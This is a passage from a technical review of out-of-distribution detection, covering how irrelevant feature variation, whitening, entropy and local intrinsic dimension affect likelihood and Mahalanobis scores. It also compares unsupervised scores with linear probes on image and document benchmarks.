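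Kirichenko and colleagues likewise hold the architecture responsible, and the two accounts are compatible up to a point. A coupling layer can exploit neighbouring pixels, and doing so improves its training objective. The Gaussian result is harder to reconcile with Havtorn and colleagues' claim that OOD pictures are in-distribution in their low-level features. The Gaussian records only the average of each pixel and the covariance of each pair, so it must have detected SVHN from low-level statistics. CIFAR-10 and SVHN evidently differ at that level, and the difference can raise or lower the likelihood a model assigns to an input, depending on how the model weights each direction of variation. The Gaussian's average log-likelihood was about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test pictures and −199,300 for SVHN. Since a Gaussian log-likelihood falls with the squared Mahalanobis distance, the extreme value for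 SVHN probably comes from deviations along directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures hardly vary.

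## Mathematical accounts of how irrelevant variation swamps a score

Just and Ghosal's Gaussian detected SVHN easily, but even a Gaussian that describes the ID data perfectly can miss inputs that deviate only modestly and in one direction out of many. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) illustrates this with pictures of birds that vary in species, pose and background, where the anomalies are birds with very long beaks. A network that computes many attributes will probably include beak length, but variation in the other attributes can hide the unusual beak length.

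### One unusual attribute among many

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, illustrate this with a toy model. Each input has $d$ attributes. In normal data they are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Anomalies have the same distribution, except that the first attribute has mean $\Delta$. The detector knows the normal distribution exactly and rejects inputs with low density. That density depends only on the squared norm $\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i x_i^2$, so the detector rejects inputs whose squared norm is large.

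For normal data, each $x_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared norm has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The shift changes only the first term, giving it mean $1+\Delta^2$ and variance $2+4\Delta^2$. An anomaly's squared norm therefore has mean $d+\Delta^2$ and variance $2d+4\Delta^2$. (The paper prints the mean as $2d+\Delta^2$ in places, but its integrals use the correct value.) The shift raises the mean score by $\Delta^2$ however many attributes there are, while the standard deviation of normal scores, $\sqrt{2d}$, grows with every attribute.

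In this model a false positive is a normal input that the detector rejects, and a true positive is an anomaly that it rejects. (FPR95 counts the opposite error, accepted OOD inputs.) For large $d$ the squared norm is approximately Gaussian, so a threshold of $d + y\sqrt{2d}$ gives a false positive rate of $P(Z>y)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For 5% false positives, $y$ is 1.645. The true positive rate is then

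$$\text{TPR} \approx P\!\left(Z > \frac{y\sqrt{2d}-\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d+4\Delta^2}}\right)$$

As $d$ grows, the fraction approaches $y - \Delta^2/\sqrt{2d}$. The two rates differ by the area under the normal curve between this value and $y$, a strip of width $\Delta^2/\sqrt{2d}$ and height $\varphi(y)$, the normal density at $y$:

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\varphi(y)$$

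The detector's advantage over random guessing thus falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The table gives the share of anomalies detected for $\Delta = 3$ at a 5% false positive rate. The approximation is poor at $d=1$. The exact value there is 85%, the share of anomalies that fall beyond the detector's cutoffs of ±1.96. The other exact values come from the noncentral chi-square distribution.

| Attributes $d$ | Standard deviation of normal scores | Detected (normal approximation) | Detected (exact) |
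|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | – | 85% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 59% | 49% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 18% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 8% | 7.5% |

The first attribute is equally informative in every row. At $d=1{,}000$, ranking inputs by that attribute alone gives an AUROC of 98%, while ranking them by squared norm gives 56%. A linear probe trained on labelled anomalies could find the useful attribute, but normal data alone gives a detector no basis for favouring it over the other 999.

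Because the detector uses the true density, poor model fit cannot explain the result. Having many attributes isn't harmful in itself. If every attribute shifted by the same amount, the total squared shift would grow in proportion to $d$, faster than the noise, and detection would improve as $d$ increased. The theorem supports the general form of the background explanation, which is that variation along irrelevant directions hides a real difference. It applies equally to pose or lighting, and it cannot establish how many irrelevant directions a real network has. It also assumes independent Gaussian attributes, and Reiss and colleagues only hypothesize that it extends to more complex distributions.

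Tabular data show a similar pattern. Reiss and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour detector on medical records, treating healthy patients as normal and diabetic patients as anomalies. They added eight attributes one at a time, starting with the most relevant. AUROC rose through the fourth attribute and fell with each one after that. In ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection, researchers appended pure noise features to existing data. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) cites losses of up to about 10% in AUROC when there were half as many noise features as original ones. The toy model predicts an effect of similar size, since multiplying $d$ by 1.5 shrinks the detector's advantage by 18%.

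*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) argues that distances to individual training examples have the same weakness, because irrelevant attributes make distances in the full feature space less meaningful. In the toy model with 1,000 attributes, normal inputs lie about 31.6 from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and anomalies lie about 31.8 away. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues scales features to length one, so its ranking depends on cosine distance. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) proves that cosine distances also concentrate around a common value as the number of dimensions increases.

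### Two directions with different spreads

The toy model gives every attribute the same variance, but the variances of real features differ widely. Suppose the ID pictures have a standard deviation of 10 along a background direction and 1 along an object direction. Their squared Euclidean distance to the mean then averages 101, of which the background contributes 100. Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance along its direction, here 100 for the background and 1 for the object.

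| Picture | Background deviation | Object deviation | Squared Euclidean | Squared Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker on open heath | 12 | 0.5 | 144.25 | 1.69 |
| Fox in a forest | 5 | 4 | 41 | 16.25 |
| Woodpecker at a new site | 15 | 0 | 225 | 2.25 |

Euclidean distance places the fox closer to the training data than either woodpecker, while Mahalanobis distance places it farther away than both. If variation in both directions is Gaussian and foxes differ from in-distribution pictures only by an average shift of 4 in the object direction, Euclidean distance detects 5.5% of foxes at a 5% false positive rate, barely better than chance, and Mahalanobis distance detects 96% at the same rate.

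The same division is a disadvantage when an engineer wants an alarm for a moved camera. A background shift of 15 adds only 2.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, as much as a shift of 1.5 in the object direction. Euclidean distance detects 32% of pictures from the new site, while Mahalanobis distance detects 25%. With 100 object directions instead of one, Euclidean distance still detects about 32%, because the background still dominates it, but Mahalanobis distance detects only about 7%. High-variance directions can also describe the object. If the training birds range from wrens to pelicans, body size varies widely, so Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to an unknown animal's unusual size.

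Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening, which removes correlations and rescales every direction to variance one (*ReMaD*, 2026). Whitened data therefore satisfy the toy model's assumption of equal variances, and the theorem applies to them. For this reason, Reiss and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion that Mahalanobis distance might solve the problem. Whitening stops a few high-variance directions from dominating, but many irrelevant directions together can still outweigh the useful ones.

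*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports results for a network with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. OOD images had clearly larger distances than ID images along the first 120 principal directions, but similar distances along the rest. The remaining directions contributed so much to the total Mahalanobis distance that the AUROC was only 75.0%.

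In other networks, low-variance directions can help detection. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with only the first 9 principal components and 20.5% with only the 10th to 512th. Yet OOD inputs varied more than ID inputs along the later components too, so those components helped detection. In the residuals that *MaRS* (2026) scores, OOD deviations relative to ID variance were 1.64 times larger in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) removed directions from either end of the spectrum and found that the useful ones depended on the model. One vision transformer had its lowest false positive rate when detection relied mainly on low-variance directions.

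The toy model can accommodate both findings. Detection strength depends on the squared shift, in units of variance, summed over the $d$ directions and divided by $\sqrt{2d}$. Adding a direction raises this ratio only if its squared shift is more than about half the average over the directions already in the sum. Low variance alone therefore does not determine whether a direction helps.

Real features also depart from the Gaussian assumption behind these calculations. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the lengths of real feature vectors were distributed differently from those of vectors simulated from the fitted Gaussians. It identifies feature length as a strong confounder of the Mahalanobis score. On the NINCO OOD test set, two similar vision models had false positive rates of 58.2% and 31.3% with this score. A large distance can thus reflect the length of a feature vector, which neither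 the toy theorem nor the two-direction example accounts for.

### Near-copies of the same feature

The covariance matrix shows how strongly redundancy affects each distance. Suppose $m$ features all measure greenness $g$, each with its own small error, so that $x_j = g + \varepsilon_j$, where $g$ has variance 1 and each error has variance $\eta^2$. The covariance matrix then has one large eigenvalue, $m+\eta^2$, for the direction in which all the features vary together. The other $m-1$ eigenvalues equal $\eta^2$ and belong to directions in which the features differ from one another.

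If greenness changes by $\delta$, the squared Euclidean distance increases by $m\delta^2$ and the squared Mahalanobis distance by $m\delta^2/(m+\eta^2)$, which is close to $\delta^2$ when the errors are small. With ten copies, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, the increases are 10 and 1.0. If only one copy changes, by 0.3, the increases are 0.09 and 8.1, so a slight disagreement between copies adds about eight times as much to the squared Mahalanobis distance as a large change in the scene.

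Even when nothing unusual happens to the copies, whitening scales the small differences between them up to unit variance. Each resulting direction adds an amount with mean 1 and variance 2 to an ID picture's squared distance, like any irrelevant attribute in the toy model. With one object feature, nine near-copies of greenness and an object shift of 3, Mahalanobis distance detects 49% of the OOD pictures at 5% false positives, the same as with nine unrelated features. Euclidean distance detects about 10%, because the nine copies act like a single background direction with a standard deviation of 3.

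Exact copies of a feature are easier to handle than near-copies. The directions in which exact copies would differ have zero variance, so the covariance matrix can't be inverted until those directions are removed. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) does this by discarding dimensions with near-zero variance. Choosing a cut-off for near-copies takes judgement, because the low-variance directions may carry the signal.

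### The entropy term in a likelihood

The toy theorem cannot explain why an image model gives SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training data. In the toy model, anomalies always have a lower log-likelihood on average than normal inputs, and extra attributes only hide the difference. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with a standard identity. Let $q$ be the distribution of the images under test and $p$ the model's distribution. Write $\log p(x)$ as $\log q(x) - \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ and average over images from $q$:

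$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the images are, even to someone who knows $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average extra log loss from predicting them with $p$ instead of $q$. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. This term raises the average loss on OOD images, but if they are much more predictable than the ID images, their lower entropy can more than offset it.

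For example, suppose every value in an ID image is independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is perfect. The OOD images have half the contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For ID data, the entropy is 1.42 nats per value and the divergence is zero, so the average log-likelihood is −1.42. For OOD data, the entropy is 0.73 and the divergence is 0.32, so the average log-likelihood is −1.04 (using unrounded values). The OOD images therefore score higher by 0.375 nats per value, or 1,152 nats over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image.

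An average says little about individual images, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound. If the OOD images lead by $\mu$ on average and the difference between a random OOD image and a random ID image has variance $\sigma^2$, Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$P(\text{OOD image scores higher}) \geq 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

In the contrast example, $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ is about $3.8/d$ for images with $d$ values. The OOD image ranks above the in-distribution image in at least 62% of pairs at $d=10$ and in more than 99.8% at $d=3{,}072$. Adding dimensions can thus make a small average advantage for OOD images reverse the correct ranking in almost every pair.

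A likelihood ratio removes the entropy. With a reference model $r$, such as the background model of Ren and colleagues, the average over $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

If $p$ is a perfect model of the ID data, the cancellation guarantees the right order on average as long as $r$ fits the OOD data at least as well as it fits the ID data. A reference that matches the half-contrast images meets this condition and gives average ratios of 0.81 for ID and −0.32 for OOD. A reference with a standard deviation of 2 doesn't meet it, and the averages are 0.32 for ID and 0.60 for OOD, which is the wrong order again.

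Likelihood ratios can fail on real images. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained a flow on SVHN and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Plain likelihood reached an AUROC of 98.7%, but taking the ratio with a background model reduced it to 30.2%.

If background and object are independent, the entropy and the divergence in the decomposition each split into a background part and an object part. A plain black background lowers the entropy, so Ren and colleagues' background explanation of the digits is a special case of the entropy account. Simple objects or low contrast can also lower the entropy, and the contrast example contains no background at all. The entropy account competes with explanations that attribute the failure to the architecture, because it predicts failure even for a perfect model.

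Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN from its greater complexity, rather than measuring the entropies, which is difficult in high dimensions. They also assume that the ID and OOD distributions have densities and cover the same set of possible images. If the two covered entirely separate sets, a perfect model would give OOD images a density of zero and the divergence would be infinite. Real models give OOD images high densities, so they concede that poor fit may be part of the problem.

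Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which they then scored with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise's standard deviation and came close to 100% once that exceeded about 0.01, or two to three grey levels out of 256. The result fits the entropy account, but it also fits the local-prediction account of Kirichenko and colleagues, because noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours. The noise may also have increased the divergence, which Kim and Yoon's bounds do not control.

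Another experiment replaced each image with pure noise. The noise was stronger for images that were less similar to ID images in the features of a pretrained network. The flow's likelihood for this noise separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 2.6% for the original images. All the information about the images came from the similarity measure, which reached 99.5% by itself. The flow only ranked the noise by strength, which it did reliably.

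In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) proved that when the entropy difference exceeds the divergence, a lower bound on the likelihood gap becomes more negative in proportion to the number of dimensions. The proof assumes that the ID dimensions, or blocks of them, are independent. They then reduced images to independent components and trained flows on different numbers of them. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC was 8.4% with 1,024 components and 34.9% with 30. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 99.3% to 86.2%. Both results moved towards chance, as they would if the gap shrank, but discarding information about the images could have the same effect.

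Reversals were rare in tabular data, where most datasets have fewer than 100 features. Across 47 tabular datasets, Kim and colleagues found that the flow's AUROC fell below 50% on only one, and 8 of 13 other detectors also scored below 50% on that dataset. Tabular features are also less correlated than pixels, so the comparison does not establish that dimension is the cause.

### High density with little probability

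A model trained on clothing never generates digits, even though it gives them a higher density than clothing. Neither entropy nor local prediction explains this. Kamkari and colleagues start from the difference between density and probability. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a very thin region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability.

Their example is a model in three dimensions made of two distant Gaussian clouds. The ID cloud is a thin sheet, with standard deviations $\sigma$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The OOD cloud is a thin thread, with standard deviations $\varepsilon$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$. It contains only a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

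$$\frac{p(\text{OOD centre})}{p(\text{ID centre})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the density is about ten times higher at the OOD centre than at the ID centre, but the model generates an OOD point only once in a million samples.

The sheet has a local intrinsic dimension of 2 and the thread of 1. This is the number of independent directions in which a point can move appreciably while staying in the dense region. Dividing probability by density gives the effective volume around a point:

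$$\text{volume} \propto \varepsilon^3\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{local dimension}}$$

Each lost dimension shrinks the volume by a factor of $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so a region can have high density but little probability. The formula also explains the direction of the reversal. If OOD images varied in more ways than the training images, a high density over them would give them a large total probability, and the model would generate them.

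To test this, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local dimension from the flow. They computed how each pixel responds to small changes in the latent variables and counted the directions with a response above a threshold calibrated on ID data. Their detector rejects an image if either its likelihood or its local dimension is low. The AUROC rose from 6.3% to 93.6% with CIFAR-10 as ID data against SVHN as OOD data, and from 7.3% to 95.1% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. It rose only from 39.1% to 65.5% on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and stayed at 98.7% on SVHN against CIFAR-10. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, and finding that pair requires OOD examples.

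Kamkari and colleagues assume that images lie near low-dimensional surfaces and that the ID and OOD surfaces don't overlap. They consider overlap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN implausible, whereas the entropy account relies on a shared set of possible images. They also reject poor fit as the main cause, because images generated by a model, which come from exactly the distribution it has learned, also received lower likelihoods than OOD images. The high density on digits is still an error relative to the real data, but the region is so thin that the error hardly affects the fit.

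The geometry does not explain why images of house numbers and digits fall in the thin, dense regions. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows favour local pixel correlations, which simple images share with the training data. Their account therefore complements the one based on low-level features. A plain background should lower the local dimension because it leaves fewer ways for an image to vary, but Kamkari and colleagues did not vary background and object separately in their experiments. The intrinsic dimension estimates that Kim and colleagues cite are lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as expected, at 19 against 26 by one method and 7 against 11 by another. These are averages over whole datasets, so they reflect both background and object.

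## Experiments comparing what features contain with what a score detects

The toy model of Reiss and colleagues does not show how many irrelevant attributes a trained network has. Researchers can look for the effect of these attributes by ranking the same inputs twice from the same features, once using labelled OOD examples and once without them.

The experiment uses a frozen network. Researchers compute its features for ID and OOD images and fit an ordinary OOD score to the ID training features alone. They also train a linear probe on features labelled ID or OOD. The probe learns a weight for each feature and ranks images by the weighted sum $w^\top\phi(x)$. Researchers then compare the two methods on the same held-out images. If the probe separates ID from OOD images much better than the score does, the features contain a difference that the score mostly misses.

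### Cars and faces

Reiss and colleagues ran this comparison on three image datasets with labelled attributes. Cars3D shows car models from different elevations and horizontal angles, RaFD shows people posing emotions with their heads at different angles, and CelebA has labels for hair and beards. Each test treated one value of one attribute, such as one facial expression, as normal and every other value as an anomaly. The unsupervised method was a nearest-neighbour score with $k=10$. The probe was trained on both normal images and anomalies, and these anomalies came from the same attribute values as those in the test.

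The table gives AUROCs for DINO, a network that learned its features from images without labels. Each figure is an average over three choices of the normal value.

| Dataset | Attribute | Nearest neighbours | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Car model | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Cars3D | Elevation | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| RaFD | Identity | 100% | 100% |
| RaFD | Expression | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | 58.5% | 87.1% |
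| CelebA | Hair style | 55.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Beard style | 60.6% | 94.2% |

The CelebA average is 58.1% for nearest neighbours and 88.7% for the probe. On RaFD, the same network and score detect an unfamiliar person perfectly but barely detect an unfamiliar expression, although the probe can recover most of the information about expression from the features. Identity and head angle are irrelevant when expression is the target, but they evidently dominate the distances. For elevation, however, the probe reaches only 83.7%, so the features hold less information about it, at least in a form that a weighted sum can use.

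Another experiment changed the features by training networks to classify one chosen attribute. Here all values but one counted as normal, which made the normal data more varied. After training on identity labels, nearest neighbours detected an unfamiliar identity with an AUROC of 99.9%. After training on head angle instead, the AUROC was 72.8%, while the probe still reached 100%. Training on head angle had left identity in the features but reduced its influence on the distances. Training on the wrong attribute can also remove information. For detecting unfamiliar elevations on Cars3D, training on horizontal angle instead of elevation lowered the nearest-neighbour score from 69.1% to 55.6% and the probe's from 99.2% to 78.7%.

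The diabetes records described earlier, where detection peaked with four of the eight attributes, fit the same interpretation. Adding the other four attributes removed nothing from the data, so the later decline must have come from how the distance combined the attributes. But none of these experiments varied the number of irrelevant attributes in images, so they support the direction of the toy model's prediction but do not test its $1/\sqrt{d}$ rate on images.

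### Dividing up the error of ImageNet networks

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to standard OOD benchmarks. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), all trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD (other ImageNet categories that don't overlap with the thousand), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). Their probe, which they call an oracle, is a linear classifier trained on ID and OOD features and tested on held-out ones.

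They then added a measurement between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle. They found the principal components of the ID and OOD features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those. For each network and OOD set they chose the number that gave the highest AUROC. Writing $A$ for AUROC, the Mahalanobis score's shortfall from a perfect result splits into three parts:

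$$1-A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}}$$

If the ordinary score reaches 75%, the score on selected components 87% and the oracle 90%, then 12 of the 25 missing points are due to irrelevant features and 10 to indistinguishable ones, with 3 left over. In the actual experiments, selecting components raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 points. For the two transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. On ImageNet-OOD, the hardest of the three sets, even the oracle couldn't separate ID from OOD images cleanly.

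The measurements don't fully support the labels on the three parts. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, but a linear classifier gives only an estimate of what the features contain. A curved boundary might separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution features better, as it did for the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Just and Ghosal's work. Selection removes irrelevant directions, but it also discards many directions with very little variance, and dividing by a small, badly estimated variance can itself do harm.

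Another experiment gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The resulting Gaussian model fitted the ID features worse at every step, yet the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose throughout. Some of the benefit of selection may therefore come from reducing the weight on low-variance directions, which can be done without knowledge of the OOD images.

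However, the choice of components did not transfer across OOD datasets. With ViT-S/16, using the first 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. So a component that only adds noise in one test can carry the signal in another. This is evidence against the idea that a network has one fixed set of background directions that a designer could delete, and it is a problem for any method that selects features using only ID data.

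Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. Across twelve models, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell slowly with size and was still above 5 points for the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. The best of six common scores did worse than the oracle at every size, and selecting components recovered much of the difference. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It finds that larger frozen image and text networks support strong detection without labels, and that the choice between a Mahalanobis score and a more local one matters less as networks grow. The two results are compatible because two scores can perform similarly while both do worse than a probe.

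### Differences the classifier doesn't use

Selecting components cannot help if the network's features don't preserve the distinction. This may be the case for Li and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those three classes but had an AUROC of 53.7% on dogs. Dogs and cats overlap in a plot of its features, but the plot covers only the first two principal components. Two directions are enough to hold three class means, so the plot mainly shows what separates the three classes. Dogs and cats could still differ along another direction.

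Directions that are almost useless for classification can be very useful for detection. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi took the 512 features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and split their principal components into two groups, the first nine, which explain about 70% of the variance, and the rest. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on each group and computed a Mahalanobis score from each, with SVHN as OOD data.

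| Components | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 classes | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 94.1% | 88.09% |
| 10–512 | 20.5% | 94.05% |
| All | 94.1% | 93.92% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%. The later components barely distinguish an aeroplane from a cat, yet they detect house numbers as well as the full set of components does. The score itself did not need class information either. When Kamoi and Kobayashi measured distance from one overall mean instead of the nearest class mean, the AUROC was again 93.92%, and it was 93.94% with the later components alone.

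They conclude that the Mahalanobis score uses different information from scores based on the classifier's confidence. To test this, they combined the single-mean version with ODIN, a softmax score that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input. They tuned the detectors on SVHN and tested them on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, adding ODIN raised the AUROC from 89.4% to 96.4%, as expected if the two scores complement each other. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%, so adding a score that uses different information evidently does not guarantee a better detector.

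The two studies also found different effects of whitening. On Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, Euclidean distance reached 89.33% against 93.92% for Mahalanobis distance, whereas moving towards Euclidean distance improved detection on Li and colleagues' ResNet-50. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in almost every respect, while ImageNet-OOD closely resembles ImageNet, so the useful directions may not be the same. Kamoi and Kobayashi did not establish whether their later components respond to colour, texture, layout, the digits themselves or something else. Their result shows that discarding what the classifier ignores can remove the OOD signal, but not whether that signal comes from the background or the object.

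### A gap produced by a faulty test

A probe can also beat a score by a wide margin because the wrong images are labeled as OOD in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this while checking a detector on Tobacco, a benchmark of scanned documents. The detector switches off random groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input. It does this 25 times per document and records how the network's final representation, or embedding, changes. The detector then applies Mahalanobis distance to the resulting signature of 77 numbers.

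With memos as the OOD class, the detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, while a linear probe on the same signatures reached 100% in all five runs. The AUROC was low because memos were one of the classes the network had been trained on, and the memos in its training set were also among the ID examples used to fit the score. The score correctly rated new memos as familiar, but the test counted this as failure. The probe was unaffected because it was trained on labels that marked memos as OOD.

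Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and retrained the networks. The table compares this test with the faulty one and with three others in which the OOD class really was new. The posts about Mac hardware come from a collection of newsgroup messages.

| OOD class | Probe on signatures | Mahalanobis on signatures | Mahalanobis on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos, present in training | 100% | 32.6% | 55.5% |
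| Memos, removed | 98.5% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Scientific documents, removed | 95.9% | 81.8% | 86.2% |
| Posts about Mac hardware, removed | 88.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% |
| SVHN, for a CIFAR-10 network | 99.9% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

Removing the memos shrank the gap on signatures from 67 points to 7. Across 19 correctly built tests, the probe scored between 87% and 100%. The best unsupervised score nearly matched it on SVHN, trailed it by 2 to 10 points in most tests with near-OOD data, and trailed it by 29 points on the Mac hardware posts. Some of these gaps compare results on different features, because the probe used the signatures and some of the competing scores used the embeddings. In one test with AG News articles as OOD data, a score on the embeddings beat the probe by 2 points, while the score on the signatures trailed the probe by 12.

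A larger experiment kept the networks fixed and changed only the examples used to fit the score. It used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and computed both the probe and the scores from the penultimate layer. A known class, or a group of five, served as the OOD data. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had AUROCs of 25% to 78% when the ID examples included training images from the class or group, and 81% to 100% when they did not. The probe's results were the same in both cases and never fell below 96%.

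Balachandran proposes a warning rule based on this contrast, which flags a possible leak when the probe reaches at least 95% and the best score stays below 65%. The rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", one on each architecture. The 52 tests share four networks, so they are not fully independent.

The false alarm occurred with the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, a test without any leak. The probe reached 95.3% and the best score 63.5%. For the ViT-B/16 on the same pair of datasets, the probe reached 97.7% and the best score 91.9%. Information about the difference between the datasets was almost equally accessible in both networks, but only the transformer's features were arranged so that an ordinary distance could detect it.

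An earlier version of the study claimed that the gap widens as OOD data get closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79. Balachandran withdrew the claim because the measure of closeness was itself the AUROC of an unsupervised detector, which is also used to calculate the gap. With a separate measure of the difference between datasets, the correlation was −0.035.

### The size of a shift and its direction

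Balachandran explains the gap in clean tests by starting from two Gaussian clouds of features with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$. Whitening turns this into the toy model, with a shift of $\delta = \lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$ standard deviations. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score depends only on $\delta$, whereas a probe can also learn the direction of the shift.

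For an ideal probe and a Mahalanobis score on $D$ features, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the AUROCs are

$$A_{\text{probe}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad A_{\text{Maha}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4D+4\delta^2}}\right)$$

The second formula restates the toy model's result as an AUROC. With 77 features and a shift of three standard deviations, the probe reaches 98% and the Mahalanobis score about 69%. The probe's formula doesn't include the number of features, though a real probe needs more labelled examples as features are added.

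Balachandran also offers a reason why Mahalanobis distance on the signatures usually did worse than the same distance on the embeddings. If $s_i$ is the share of the squared shift that lies along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of ID data there, the squared length of the shift in standard deviations is

$$\delta^2 = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\lambda_i}$$

In four tests, the 10% of directions with the most variance accounted for 86 to 94% of the squared shift. The 10% with the least variance accounted for at most 0.5%, but dividing by their tiny variances raised their share of $\delta^2$ to 9 to 27%. Balachandran regards this as weight wasted on noise.

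The arithmetic alone does not support that reading. If a tenth of the directions supply about a tenth of $\delta^2$ or more, their share of the signal, measured in standard deviations, is at least roughly proportional to their number, and they would be worth keeping if the variances were known exactly. The harm would have to come from errors in estimating small variances, which Balachandran also mentions. Moving from Mahalanobis towards Euclidean distance gave mixed results, as one would expect if the size of those errors varied. With a network trained on film reviews, the AUROC rose from 86.8% to 90.8% on newsgroup posts but fell from 83.8% to 80.8% on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

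### Why a probe is a reference and not a detector

A probe needs examples of the inputs it should detect, but in deployment an OOD input may be of a kind that nobody has collected. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and to use a third output for OOD images, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Reiss and colleagues' probes avoided this problem only because their training anomalies had the same attribute values as the test anomalies.

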